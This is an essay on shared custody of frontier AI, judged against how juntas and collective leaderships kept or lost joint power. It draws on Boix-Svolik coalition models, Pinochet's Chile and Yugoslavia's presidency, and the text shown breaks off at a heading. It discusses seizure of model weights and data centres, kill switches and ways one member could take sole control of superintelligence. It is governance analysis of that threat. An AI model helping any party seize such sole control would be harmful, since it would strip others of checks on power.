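# Shared control of advanced AI, judged by how ruling groups have kept or lost joint power

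## What shared custody of AI means and what makes joint power last

Shared custody of an AI system is an arrangement under which nobody can train, release or use the system in specified ways unless several separate parties agree. These parties may be states, companies, military commanders or officials. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, and look ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, though definitions vary. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses a stricter definition, under which the AI must also do the work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

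The case for shared custody of AI starts from the fact that nobody rules alone. A president needs soldiers who obey, officials who turn up for work and firms that pay tax, and any of these people can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check on power. A person, company or state in sole control of superintelligence might then answer to no one. One of Forethought's aims is that no single country ends up controlling superintelligence, because sole control would raise the risk of a world dictatorship.

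The worry rests on three disputed premises: superintelligence is possible, its first owner can keep a lead long enough to use it, and the system will obey whoever gives it orders. Shared custody affects only who gives the orders. If nobody can make a superintelligence obey, a committee in charge of it is hardly better placed than one person, except that more people could call a halt beforehand.

Small groups have agreed to share decisive power before, in military juntas, communist party leaderships and nuclear alliances. Some of those agreements lasted many years, and others ended with one member in charge. Political scientists have studied why, mostly in dictatorships, where no court can hold the rulers to their agreements. States that shared a superintelligence would be in much the same position.

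### Four proposed forms

The most ambitious form is a multinational project in which several governments jointly fund and oversee AGI development. Members pool money, chips and researchers, and under some plans they also promise to stop training frontier models outside the project.

A board is a group of directors or governors who make decisions about an AI system. Each member may have one vote, or votes may be weighted by how much each member has invested. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* describes a corporate variant, in which a wide range of investors own shares in an AGI company.

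Control can also depend on a k-of-n key, a secret split among n holders so that any k of them, but no fewer, can recover it. If five states hold a three-of-five key to an encrypted model, no two of them can open it on their own, but if two lose their shares, the other three still can.

Veto rights let one member stop a decision that all the others want. A veto can be legal, based on an agreement such as a treaty clause that requires a named member's consent, or physical, based on something the member holds, such as a switch that shuts down a data centre. When every member has a veto, the group works under a unanimity rule.

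A single plan can use all four forms. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", for example, is a plan for a multinational project with a board, weighted votes, split keys and vetoes. Considering the forms separately is still useful because they fail in different ways. Somebody can defeat a board by winning control of its seats, while a split key fails if somebody already has a copy of what it locks.

### Why possession matters

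Developers train an AI model by running a program that adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and, with some further training, change how it behaves. The weights are a computer file, so a thief or a disloyal member can copy them without taking the original, and no treaty can guarantee that the copy will be recovered.

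Computing power is harder to steal. Large models run on great numbers of specialised chips in data centres, which are big, use a lot of electricity and cannot be moved quickly. But every data centre stands on some state's territory, within reach of its police and army. Even if that state's partners own half the building and hold two thirds of the votes, the state could still send soldiers to seize it.

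Forethought plans for the possibility that the United States takes full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI. In *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, the company stays under the law of its home country, whose government could block a product release or shut down development. Legal devices that multinational companies use would make seizure as difficult and costly as possible. Whether they are enough depends on how much the asset is worth. A government might respect foreign shareholders in a copper mine to protect its reputation with investors. But it could reasonably expect superintelligence to be worth more than any damages a court might award, and it might doubt that anyone could collect them.

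Some designs split the weights and chips between different members because each is of little use alone. A member with only the weights cannot run the model at scale, while one with only the data centre has to train its own model. This protection weakens over time because a patient member can stockpile chips or train a replacement model in secret, and a member's physical veto lasts only while the others need what it holds.

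### Sharing benefits and sharing power

*Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023), a review of research on how dictators bargain with rivals, sets two conditions for a power-sharing deal. The deal must divide the benefits of rule between the ruler and a challenger, meaning anyone who could threaten the ruler's position. It must also reallocate power, so that going back on the deal would harm the ruler. Oil-rich states of the Arabian Peninsula meet only the first condition. Citizens of Saudi Arabia get well-paid public jobs and in return stay out of political organisation, but the jobs give them no means of holding the ruler to the bargain. Meng and colleagues call such an arrangement a pure spoils transfer.

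Many promises about AI would fall into that class. A leading state or company could offer everyone else cheap access to its models, part of its profits or a block of shares. If it can withdraw these whenever it likes, it has shared only benefits.

Power-sharing differs from a gift because it is enforced, meaning that whoever breaks the arrangement stands to lose by it. One kind of enforcement is institutional and works through rules, courts and control of the agenda. After England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament passed budgets that expired after one year, so the Crown had to keep coming back to Parliament for money to run the government. A court outside a regime can also constrain it. From the 1890s to the 1960s the Democratic Party ran the states of the American South as one-party regimes, but they were still subject to the federal constitution. When the Supreme Court struck down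 whites-only primary elections in 1944, those regimes had too much to lose by defying the ruling.

Both examples had a strong institution to rely on. Meng and colleagues describe a Catch-22 for everyone else: a ruler's promise to be bound by an institution is not credible when the institution is weak, and most dictatorships have weak institutions. Sudan's military promised in 2019 to hold elections within 39 months, but nothing could enforce the promise, and the military was still ruling in 2022. A new international body for AGI would have no history of anyone obeying it, so the Catch-22 would fully apply in its early years, which might be the most important ones.

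Strong institutions carry the opposite risk, that a small concession can lead to larger ones until the ruler has given away far more than he meant to. A ruler who foresees this may refuse to make the first concession. The leading state in an AI project would have the same reason to be wary of a board whose powers could grow.

The other kind of enforcement is coercive. Members can use force or withhold something vital. A dictator may appoint a defence minister who does not depend on him, or let former rebels keep their weapons. But weapons that can be used to defend a share of power can usually be used to seize the rest. Iraq's Kurds had their own militia, the Peshmerga, so Baghdad had more to lose by breaking its autonomy deals with them. When wars had weakened Baghdad, after 1991 and again after 2003, the militia and the existing Kurdish government allowed the region to secede in all but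 name. Meng and colleagues call this the threat-enhancing effect of sharing power, and they suspect that few arrangements strengthen a ruler's promise to share power without also strengthening the threat to the ruler.

For AI this counts against the simplest design, in which every member keeps a full copy of the weights and a data centre to run them. That design protects each member from being cut out, but it also lets any member leave and run the system alone. It seems better to give each member the power to stop the system without the power to run it. A kill switch comes close to this. A member could still extort the others by threatening to use the switch over an unrelated quarrel, but that is a smaller danger than conquest.

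Members without any force can punish by leaving, which Meng and colleagues call exit. Medieval merchants could hide movable wealth from the king's collectors, and many monarchs granted towns charters and seats in parliament in return for taxes on trade. In China today, the rule of law is firmer in regions where foreign investors dominate, because those investors can take their money elsewhere. The members of an AI project could withdraw chips, engineers, electricity or funds. Exit mostly avoids the threat-enhancing effect, since a supplier that stops shipping chips hurts the strongest member without gaining the means to replace that member.

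Meng and colleagues set three conditions for a strong ruler to share power: the others must be able to punish him credibly if he leaves them out, they must be willing to hold back once he lets them in, and he must be willing to live with less. In one of the formal models they review, some rulers could stay in office permanently by sharing power but refuse, because they prefer a rich life in office that may end badly to a constrained one. A state convinced it is about to win a race to superintelligence might make the same calculation.

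In Meng's earlier work, rulers are weakest when they take office and grow stronger as they settle in, so a great deal depends on the early period. Ahmadou Ahidjo, the first president of Cameroon, took office without broad support and had to share power to avoid a coup, while Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire, who began as the celebrated father of his nation, did not. If AI developers follow the same pattern, the other developers can bind the leading one while its lead is still modest, but perhaps not afterwards.

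Researchers disagree on whether sharing power makes a regime safer on balance. In postcolonial Africa, some studies find that bringing rivals into government helped them stage coups, while others find that it placated them. Meng and colleagues trace the difference to an assumption about how firmly a ruler can commit to sharing power. Where that commitment is weak, insiders expect betrayal and have little to lose by striking first.

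### How a leader outgrows his allies

A commitment to share power weakens as one member becomes more powerful. Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, modelled a dictator who uses his position to gain power at his allies' expense, while the allies try to deter him by threatening a coup. The model produces two kinds of regime. In a contested dictatorship, the allies can still remove the leader and he has to take them into account. In an established dictatorship, they no longer can, and personal rule has replaced collective leadership, in which no one can decide alone.

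Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that a leader's allies may not resist a small grab for power because rebellion is dangerous and might fail, so stopping the grab may not seem worth the risk. After several small grabs, the leader is too strong to stop. Stalin started as the first among equals in the Soviet leadership, and after the Purges of the 1930s he had unlimited power over the fate of every Soviet official. On Svolik's account, such a rise should be rare, but it can happen in any kind of dictatorship.

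In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik model the process mathematically. They set the total political power in a country to 1, of which the leader personally holds a share λ. To take office, he needs a coalition with a share of at least κ0, so he recruits allies who together hold κ0 − λ. Once in office, he has the advantages of an incumbent and can survive with a smaller share, κt. An early draft of the paper used a single threshold, but the version published in 2013 uses both.

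Now suppose a fraction r of the allies, measured by the power they hold, goes over to a challenger. The leader keeps his own share and that of the loyal allies, which makes κ0 − r(κ0 − λ) in all. He falls when this drops below κt. The tipping point is therefore

r* = (κ0 − κt) / (κ0 − λ).

Suppose κ0 is 0.60 and κt is 0.50. The leader can lose 0.10 of the total, whatever his own share. As his share grows, that 0.10 becomes a larger fraction of his allies' combined power.

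| Leader's own share (λ) | Share the allies bring (0.60 − λ) | Fraction of allies who must rebel (r*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | one third |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | one half |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | two thirds |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | all |

A leader whose share of total power rises from 0.40 to 0.50 becomes much harder to remove, though the change may look small from the outside. At 0.40, half his allies could bring him down. The requirement rises to two-thirds of them at 0.45 and to all of them at 0.50, so the second half of the increase protects him more than the first. If he gains any more power, his allies can't remove him even by acting together.

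Bringing down a leader also doesn't guarantee that anyone can replace him. At λ = 0.50, everyone else holds a combined 0.50, less than the 0.60 that a new government needs. Boix and Svolik's early draft excludes such cases by assuming that a coalition without the leader could always govern. In a real crisis, the prospect of having no government would give waverers one more reason not to act against the leader.

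The threshold for staying in power can also move, and with AI this may be the more important change. If λ stays at 0.40 and automated systems take over enough police and office work to lower κt from 0.50 to 0.40, the formula gives r* = 0.20/0.20. All the allies must then rebel to remove the leader, because he needs them less, even though he has taken nothing from them.

So far the calculation treats a rebellion as a matter of numbers, but each ally also has to choose without knowing what the others will do, since people plot in secret. In the model, an ally who stays loyal receives b if the leader survives and nothing if he falls. An ally who defects receives the challenger's offer, θ, whether or not the rebellion succeeds, but loses p if it fails. Each ally has a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. An ally whose estimate leaves her exactly undecided cannot tell how many of the others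 have seen a better offer than she has. To her, every turnout from none to all is therefore equally likely, and the chance that too few rebel to succeed is r*. Loyalty is then worth r* × b to her and rebellion θ − r* × p, which are equal when θ = r*(b + p).

A leader's growth thus protects him in two ways. When r* doubles from one half to one, twice as many allies have to move against him, and the offer needed to tempt each of them also doubles. Even if he cheats them and b falls to zero, the challenger still has to offer r* × p, so a leader who is both strong and cruel can break his word openly without any ally moving against him.

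Allies in a ruling coalition often cannot tell whether the leader is cheating, and institutions such as ruling councils, politburos and legislatures help them find out. In Boix and Svolik's model, there are benefits to share in good times and none in crises, so an ally who gets nothing does not know whether there is a crisis or the leader has cheated. A leader who cheats can blame hard times, and allies who suspect cheating may rebel even when the leader has kept his word. A council with fixed meeting dates and known members and rules reduces this uncertainty, because its members exchange information and everyone can see when a meeting is cancelled or a rule is broken. Ruling coalitions with such bodies survive in conditions that would break up coalitions without them.

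A council lets members see a breach but does not give them the strength to punish it, so it is useful only while the threat of rebellion is credible. Boix and Svolik conclude that rulers abandon institutions when the balance of power shifts markedly in their favour.

Meng and colleagues review other theories in which an institution can create the threat it relies on. Once agents of the regime can talk in a court or parliament, each knows that the others know of an abuse, and an offence against one becomes an offence against all. Boix and Svolik accept that this could happen in principle, but when lives are at stake they expect people to look at who has power and what they stand to gain. If shared expectations are enough, a clear and public AI treaty would do much to sustain joint control by itself. Otherwise, the treaty's strength would depend on how chips, model weights and staff are distributed.

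### What the counts show

Svolik collected data on 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. How they lost it is clear in 303 cases. Insiders, whom Svolik defines as people in the leader's inner circle, government or security forces, removed 205 of these leaders, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings brought down 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention ended the rule of the remaining 16.

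A dictator is thus in more danger from his colleagues than from a popular uprising. However, the 68 percent is not the rate at which power-sharing fails. The data leave out natural deaths and exits under a constitution, including a vote by a ruling body. Stalin died of a stroke and so does not appear, though power-sharing around him had failed almost completely. Nikita Khrushchev does appear, because Leonid Brezhnev pushed him out in 1964, but his removal could equally count as a success for collective leadership, since his colleagues were still strong enough to remove him.

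Boix and Svolik find that leaders whose coalitions work through institutions last longer and are less likely to fall in an economic downturn. They also tested the claim that institutions depend on the balance of power. Nobody can measure that balance directly, so they used two stand-ins, the concentration of a country's exports and the end of the Cold War. Both were related to the presence of legislatures in the direction the theory predicts. But the stand-ins are rough, and an obvious rival explanation for the tenure result is that leaders who feel safe can risk having a legislature. A leader's long tenure also doesn't show whether the partners kept their share of power, which is what a partner in shared custody wants to know.

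The existence of a council or party is weak evidence that power is shared. According to Boix and Svolik, between 80 and 90 percent of dictatorships had at least one political party throughout the period from 1950 to 1990. In many of them, no party restrained the dictator. Meng and colleagues point to the party's origin. A party that existed before the regime took power tends to have its own base, while one founded by a sitting president is usually his instrument. In the ECPS interview *The Rise of Personalist Leaders Is Fueling Unpredictable Global Conflict*, Erica Frantz, a political scientist who studies personal rule, similarly treats parties that leaders create for themselves as an early warning sign.

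Personal rule has meanwhile become more common among autocracies. *How Personalist Politics is Changing Democracies* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that personalist regimes made up 23 percent of all autocracies in 1988 and 40 percent in 2010. In these regimes, neither the party nor the security forces exert control independently of the leader. The figures stop in 2010, and for later years CNAS relies on examples such as Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Nicaragua under Daniel Ortega. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, who studied the components of personal rule from 1946 to 2010, also describe it as increasing. Their review of earlier work finds that it emerges when a dictator has some advantage that frees him from elite control and the threat of a coup. Superintelligence controlled by one person would be a greater advantage of this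 kind than any dictator has had.

The rise from 23 to 40 percent does not show how many collective leaderships turned into personal rule. The share could go up because new dictators took power or because other kinds of autocracy became democracies, even if no junta or politburo changed its character. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) also argue that authority can gradually gather in one executive, in democracies as well as dictatorships, while the regime keeps its old classification. China is a difficult case. CNAS cites post-Mao China as an example of collective leadership, while Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common* counts China among today's personalist dictatorships, though the same party has been in office throughout.

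Almost all of this evidence concerns one leader and his allies. Several forms of shared custody would instead join partners who start out roughly equal, where the danger is that some of them combine to exclude another. If three members each hold a third of the power and it takes half to govern, none of them can act alone, but any two can shut out the third. The formula for r* does not apply to that case until one of the two has become stronger than the other. AI companies also differ from dictators in that they operate under courts that can enforce a contract, at least as long as the government does not want control of the AI for itself.

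When a power-sharing deal holds because everyone fears the punishment for breaking it, the punishment never happens and leaves no trace. An observer who sees members following the rules cannot easily tell whether they respect the rules or fear force, and more data would not solve this problem. Meng and colleagues consider the two motives very difficult to disentangle, and they leave open whether groups that start with armed threats can come to rely on rules alone. Individual cases are therefore more informative than totals, because historians can examine what each member held and what happened when members clashed.

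### Five questions to put to every arrangement

In the model, the leader can act alone once his own share reaches the share he needs to stay in power. For an AI system, the relevant share is whatever it takes to run it: the weights, the chips, the electricity, the staff and, where the rules still bind, the votes. A member may in fact hold all of these even if the charter describes it as one of nine. Any assessment of who can act alone also needs a date, because a member that cannot do so this year may be able to after one more data centre or one more round of automation.

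Partners who cannot act alone may still be able to refuse, and their leverage then depends on what they can withhold. Withholding a signature gives a member some leverage if a court or a powerful outsider backs it, while withholding troops, chips, a share of a key or electricity gives some even without a court. Each of these assets should be judged by how long the strongest member could manage without it and whether it would let its owner seize control.

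Councils and inspections help only if members learn of a breach while they can still respond. A dictator who purges his rivals needs months, and the remaining members can see who is missing. Copying a file of AI weights may take hours and leave the original in place, so members could have far less time to detect the breach and respond. They also could not undo the copying as they might reinstate a dismissed minister.

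A formal majority against the leader is no check on him if he has chosen its members. Dictators replace high court judges, fire party leaders or fill a legislature with followers, and afterwards the institution looks much as it did before. Judging shared control therefore requires checking whether one member can capture the others' seats or votes through appointments, dismissals, share purchases or the power to admit new members. In the model, the power of an ally whom the leader controls counts as part of λ. With the numbers used above, a leader who starts at 0.40 and quietly wins over half of his allies' combined power reaches 0.50, and from there only a unanimous revolt by the rest can remove him.

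Every arrangement for sharing power has a default, which is what happens if no decision passes, and this determines who needs whose consent. England's Parliament gained its hold over the Crown because a budget lapsed unless it was renewed. If an AI system is switched off when members disagree, each member gains great leverage by refusing to agree. If the system keeps running on its last instructions, the member in physical possession can wait rather than compromise. But when the default is "off", an emergency or a rival outside the group will make deadlock look intolerable, giving any member able to bypass the others its best excuse to do so.

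## Chile's junta, 1973 to 1990: four commanders with a veto each

On 11 September 1973 Chile's armed forces and national police overthrew Salvador Allende, the elected president. Within a day their chiefs had formed a junta of four: General Augusto Pinochet of the army, Admiral José Toribio Merino of the navy, General Gustavo Leigh of the air force and General César Mendoza of the Carabineros, the national police. Robert Barros's *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002), which draws on the junta's own minutes, is the fullest account of how they shared power. The four claimed the "Supreme Command of the Nation", a phrase that Barros notes had no precedent in Chilean constitutional law. The phrase did not define the extent of their power or how they would divide it.

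At first the four commanders held every power jointly, and Pinochet's presidency of the junta was a matter of protocol. They had meant to rotate the presidency but dropped the plan in 1974. In June they adopted Decree Law 527, which gave executive power to the junta's president and left lawmaking, including constitutional changes, to all four. Leigh accepted Pinochet as president only under pressure from Merino and Mendoza. In December the junta made Pinochet President of the Republic.

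Gustavo Cuevas, a law professor who advised the junta, explained the scheme in *El estatuto jurídico de la Junta de Gobierno* (1974). Chile's statute kept the other commanders as Pinochet's partners and sorted decisions by how much of their consent he needed. In Peru, also under military rule, the army commander was president and the heads of the navy and air force were only his ministers.

| What Pinochet needed | Decisions |
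|---|---|
| Nobody's consent | Issuing regulations, conducting foreign relations, declaring a state of siege against an external attack |
| To hear the others first | Deploying the armed forces, appointing judges, granting pardons |
| The junta's agreement | Appointing ministers, governors and diplomats, ratifying treaties, declaring a state of siege over internal unrest |
| A decree law from the junta | Making or changing any law, including the constitution |

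The junta had to make every decision unanimously, a rule that Cuevas himself called draconian. Each commander could therefore veto any decision in the last two rows.

### Why a commander's refusal counted

The statute's text allowed Pinochet to send troops anywhere after only hearing from the other commanders. Because he led the largest service, one might expect him to act even without a colleague's signature.

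Barros traces the strength of the vetoes to Chile's long practice of organising its military as separate, independent services. Naval officers depended on the navy for their careers and served under Merino's command. Pinochet could promote or retire army officers, but not ships' captains or squadron leaders. If Merino refused to sign a decree law, Pinochet could not turn to a more obliging admiral, because the admirals answered to Merino. The services also sought weapons separately. In 1974 the US embassy in Chile forwarded to the State Department a letter in which Leigh asked for 36 combat aircraft, missile batteries and radars for the air force (Telegram 303).

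To overrule a colleague by force, Pinochet would have had to use the army against another armed service. The army would probably have won, but with losses. The U.S. State Department's 1975 intelligence memorandum, *Chile After Two Years of Military Rule*, describes him as unwilling to show division to a hostile outside world. It also reports that his officers feared an attack by Peru, which was buying Soviet arms and had lost a war to Chile in the nineteenth century. The prospect of that war gave Pinochet good reason not to fight his own navy.

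The smaller services were also safe partners for the army because none of them could easily have governed Chile without it. Unlike Iraq's Kurds, they had no region of their own that could break away.

The arrangement came under strain early. According to the State Department memorandum, Leigh resented Pinochet for running a "one-man show", and in August 1975 the two nearly clashed openly. Pinochet apparently gave way when all three of his colleagues demanded that he consult them more regularly before making important decisions and appointments.

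### Leigh's removal, July 1978

Three years later Leigh was isolated within the junta. Pinochet had called a plebiscite without the consent of at least two of the other members, according to the Transnational Institute's *Letelier Probe Threatens Pinochet Rule*, and Leigh had publicly called the move stupid. On 18 July 1978 the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* published an interview in which he pressed for a return to democracy. According to Makinde (2019), he added that he would reconsider his place in the junta if the Chilean state turned out to have been involved in the murder of Orlando Letelier, a former ambassador killed by a car bomb in Washington in 1976.

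Within a week Pinochet, Merino and Mendoza had removed Leigh from the junta and his command, as AP reported at the time. They replaced him with Fernando Matthei, the health minister and the only air force man in Pinochet's cabinet. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Chile* (1985) says that Leigh "resigned". AP's version is more convincing, because most of the air force's other generals left with him, some against their will.

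Leigh lost his seat once the other three commanders agreed to remove him, although two rules should have protected him. A 1976 decree allowed a member's term to end only through death, resignation or permanent incapacity, and none of these plainly applied to a commander whose colleagues wanted him gone. A unanimity rule, taken literally, also gives a member a say over his own expulsion. Leigh could veto a law, but he needed the support of at least one colleague to keep his seat. A state that held one of several vetoes over an AI system would be in the same position if it had annoyed all the other members.

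But the three kept the air force's seat and the unanimity rule. Matthei joined as the junior member, with the same veto Leigh had held. Merino and Mendoza presumably saw that if Pinochet could legislate without the air force, he could soon legislate without them.

By then the junta was also arguing about a constitution. As Barros describes in *Constitutionalization without Transition*, its members had issued partial constitutional acts in 1976 as a ploy to hold off foreign critics, and had accidentally started a sharp quarrel over how long military rule should last and what form it should take. Pinochet tried to combine executive and legislative power, and the commanders of the navy and air force successfully resisted him. The 1980 constitution ended the quarrel with a compromise. It kept Pinochet as president for eight years from March 1981 and left the junta in charge of lawmaking, still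 by unanimity. To outsiders it looked like a device for prolonging his rule, because his colleagues had won by keeping the junta unchanged.

### The Constitutional Tribunal in 1985

The new constitution required a plebiscite near the end of those eight years, in which Chileans would accept or reject a single candidate for president. The government had already held a plebiscite on the constitution itself, in September 1980. There were no electoral rolls, political parties were illegal, and officials counted blank ballots as votes in favour. The official result was 67 percent for and 30 percent against.

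A repeat seemed likely. The constitution provided for an independent electoral court, but under the junta's bill the court would not have started work until the first elections to Congress, after the plebiscite. The Constitutional Tribunal had to review the bill before it took effect, because it was an organic constitutional law, one of the laws that filled in the constitution's outline. In September 1985 the Tribunal held that the electoral court must be in place for the plebiscite. The junta complied, and over the next three years it passed laws that brought back electoral rolls, legal parties and party observers at polling stations.

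The Supreme Court chose three of the Tribunal's seven members, the National Security Council two, the junta one and Pinochet one. They were not a group of opponents, and earlier in 1985 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights had called the Tribunal's powers very limited. But no single ruler had picked a majority, and overruling the Tribunal lawfully was hard. Amending the constitution now required the signatures of all four junta members and then a plebiscite, whereas before 1981 the four signatures had been enough. Barros's title for his chapter on these years, *Even Custom Shoes Bind*, refers to these limits on the junta.

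Obeying the ruling also required little sacrifice in 1985. The vote was three years off and the rulers expected to win it, so they may have seen a fair count as a low-risk way to gain respectability. The junta did follow a rule it had tried to avoid, but the ruling doesn't show whether it would have done so if its members had known what they would lose.

### The night of 5 October 1988

In August 1988 the Catholic Church asked the junta to nominate a candidate the whole country could accept, and Merino replied that it was "too late", the Los Angeles Times reported. The commanders nominated Pinochet at the end of that month.

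Pinochet lost on 5 October, with about 56 percent of valid votes against him. The government held back the results during the evening, while the opposition's own count showed he had clearly lost. After midnight Pinochet called the other commanders to the presidential palace. They now included Rodolfo Stange, who had succeeded Mendoza as head of the police in 1985. On his way in, Matthei told waiting reporters that the "No" had won. By Matthei's later account, Pinochet then asked the commanders for emergency powers and they refused to sign.

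Their signatures mattered because Pinochet could declare a state of emergency alone, but needed the junta's agreement to declare a state of siege or change the constitution's timetable. He also needed people to control the streets, but the police answered to Stange, and the navy and air force were not going to help. Matthei's remark to the press also meant that nobody could announce a false victory without contradicting a member of the junta.

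Most of what is known about the meeting comes from Matthei, who had good reason to present himself well, although his words to the reporters were public. The opposition's own vote count and the attention of foreign governments also helped the commanders, because they would have made fraud difficult even for a united junta. Defeat did not ruin Pinochet, who remained president until March 1990 and commanded the army for eight years after that. A ruler who stood to lose everything might have tested whether the army would act without the other services.

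Matthei, the minister Pinochet had helped to put in Leigh's place in 1978, did the most to stop him. By 1988 Matthei had led the air force for ten years, and Pinochet could not appoint a new commander without the junta's agreement. Helping to choose a partner's representative does not guarantee control over him if he then commands a force of his own.

### Did Pinochet rule alone?

Until Barros's book, most scholars described Chile as a personal dictatorship. They argued that Pinochet took over the executive, left the other commanders only to approve his decisions, and ended the careers of possible rivals by manipulating army promotions and retirements. They saw the 1980 constitution as simply a way to keep him in power. Some writers date his full personal rule from Leigh's removal.

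The secret police are the strongest evidence for this view. The junta founded the National Intelligence Directorate (DINA) in 1974, and on paper it reported to all four members, but in practice its director reported to Pinochet. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), four US State Department officers judged it "probable" that Pinochet had ordered the killing of Letelier. Such an order did not require the junta's unanimous consent. In October 1986, according to *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1986), Pinochet gave the army's seat on the junta to the director of the secret police and retired nine generals, apparently because they were at odds with him.

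Barros began his research believing that Pinochet ruled personally, but changed his mind in the archives. He worked through more than 300 volumes of files on the junta's laws, which record each commander's amendments and objections. He also read verbatim minutes of the junta's meetings, which a retired officer lent him and which matched extracts he had already found at the Constitutional Tribunal. He concludes that the regime was "not personalist" and that Pinochet never achieved the dominance commonly attributed to him.

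Much of the familiar evidence, such as Pinochet's long rule and the junta's unanimous votes, fits both a dictator who ran everything and the chairman of a group that mostly agreed. The two accounts differ on what should have happened when Pinochet wanted something that needed his colleagues' consent and they refused. If he ruled alone, he should have got it anyway. He failed to get it in the dispute over the constitution and again in October 1988, and he seems to have retreated in 1975. The best evidence that he ruled alone is the plebiscite he called over his colleagues' objections.

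The minutes, however, record only what the commanders said in formal session, so a private threat or an order to DINA would not appear there. This makes them poor evidence about repression, although they are excellent evidence about lawmaking. The most defensible reading is that Pinochet personally ruled the army, the ministries and the secret police, while law and the constitution stayed under joint control. This is a narrower claim than either side makes. If it is right, Chile is also hard to count as a personal dictatorship, as some studies do when they argue that such regimes last longer than other military governments.

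### Members and outsiders

Truth commissions that Chile set up after 1990 found that the regime had killed or forcibly disappeared more than 3,000 people. They recognised more than 40,000 victims in all, most of them survivors of political imprisonment and torture.

The vetoes did not protect these people. The junta declared a state of siege on the day of the coup and a state of war the day after. It founded DINA by a decree law that any member could have blocked, and none did. Barros, who describes the limits on Pinochet, is equally clear that no institution restrained the four commanders when they agreed. The courts failed to protect individuals even through the *recurso de amparo*, a writ similar to habeas corpus, and many judges did not try. Hilbink's *Judges beyond Politics in Democracy and Dictatorship* (2007) sets out to explain why judges who had trained under democratic governments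 supported the regime so strongly.

The independence of the services made the vetoes strong, but it also let each commander treat his own prisoners as he chose. The air force held its own political trials in 1974. In 1975 the navy began a secret trial of nine people, including former officials of Allende's government who had just been released from detention. Leigh argued that year against holding political prisoners indefinitely, according to the State Department memorandum, but he did not refuse to sign other measures until the practice ended.

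A veto protects its holder, while people without one depend on a member caring enough about them to use his influence on their behalf. In Chile, no member did so in the years when the killing was at its worst. Outsiders benefited in 1988 because the navy and air force wanted rules that would bind Pinochet, and some of those rules also guaranteed a fair vote count. The rulers still protected their own men. Maravall and Przeworski's *Power, Rules, and Compliance* (2009) reports that Pinochet warned in October 1989 that "if someone touches one of my men, the rule of law is over".

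A treaty for shared custody of AI that reliably stops five states from using a system against one another may therefore still leave them free to use it together against a sixth state or their own citizens. Protecting outsiders requires either rules on use that the members cannot waive, even by unanimous agreement, or a veto held by outsiders.

### The five questions applied to the junta

No member of the junta could make law alone at any time in its sixteen and a half years, but a great deal of power could be used without passing a law. From 1981 Pinochet could declare by himself that internal peace was in danger and then, for renewable periods of six months, arrest people, banish them to remote places or expel them from the country. If the members of an AI project could veto training new models but not everyday use, they would similarly be unable to block much of what was done with the models.

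Each of the other commanders could withhold his signature, and each had a navy, an air force or a police force behind him. These forces kept their value because Pinochet could not build substitutes for them.

Members learned of a breach quickly if it concerned legislation, since every bill circulated among the commanders with a record of who objected to what. They had much less ability to monitor the secret police, because the regime compartmentalized information so that only a handful of top officers could see all of it. Nearly two years after Letelier's death, Leigh, one of the four commanders ruling the country, was still saying that state involvement might or might not be confirmed.

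Pinochet captured only the army's seat outright. After 1981 an army general whom he could replace at any time sat on the junta in his place. This gave him a veto over legislation but not a majority. The unanimity rule made capturing seats less rewarding, because a second or third would have added nothing. Under majority voting, two more seats would have given him control of every law.

Deadlock among the commanders usually suited Pinochet. When they could not agree on a law, the old law stood and he went on governing under it. If they had failed to agree on a candidate in 1988, the choice would have passed to the National Security Council, which decided by simple majority. Its eight members included Pinochet, his army representative, the head of his advisory Council of State and a comptroller he had appointed with the junta's agreement. Pinochet could therefore still have been nominated if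 Merino and Matthei had vetoed him.

If Pinochet lost the plebiscite, the constitution gave him and the junta one more year in office, followed by open elections. Only a unanimous junta could begin to change that timetable. When he lost on the night of 5 October 1988, he needed every member's support to change it, and any one of them could stop him by doing nothing.

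## Two collective leaderships that broke down: Yugoslavia and China

Each of Chile's four commanders had an armed service to back his veto, but the members of Yugoslavia's presidency did not, and neither did most of the men who ran China's Communist Party after Mao. In Yugoslavia, one republic took control of other members' seats until the presidency could no longer decide anything. In China, one leader set aside the rules on sharing power, and nobody was both willing and strong enough to stop him.

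### Yugoslavia's eight votes

Yugoslavia was a communist federation of six republics. One of them, Serbia, contained two self-governing provinces, Vojvodina and Kosovo. Josip Broz Tito led the country from the Second World War until he died in May 1980. Constitutional amendments created a collective presidency in 1971, but parliament could re-elect Tito as president any number of times. An expert witness at the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, agreed that the rotating presidency took effect only after Tito's death.

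From then on each of the eight republics and provinces had one seat, and until 1988 the head of the Communist Party had a ninth. The members jointly commanded the Yugoslav People's Army. Every May the chair passed to the next member in a fixed order. A decision needed five votes out of eight, though according to Borisav Jović, Serbia's member from 1989, some decisions about the armed forces needed six.

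Serbia had 9 million of the federation's 24 million people but only one of the eight votes in the presidency, and its own provinces could vote against it. The 1974 constitution also required consensus on important federal matters, which gave every republic and province a veto. Šturanović (2024) argues in *Federalizam po Ustavu SFRJ iz 1974. godine* that this requirement blocked decision-making. Even so, the presidency's chair changed hands on time for ten years. Kosovo's member held it in 1986, and in May 1990 Slovenia's member, Janez Drnovšek, handed it to Jović. In his memoir, *Escape from Hell*, Drnovšek recalls that Jović took a hard line from his first speech.

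### How Serbia gained three more seats

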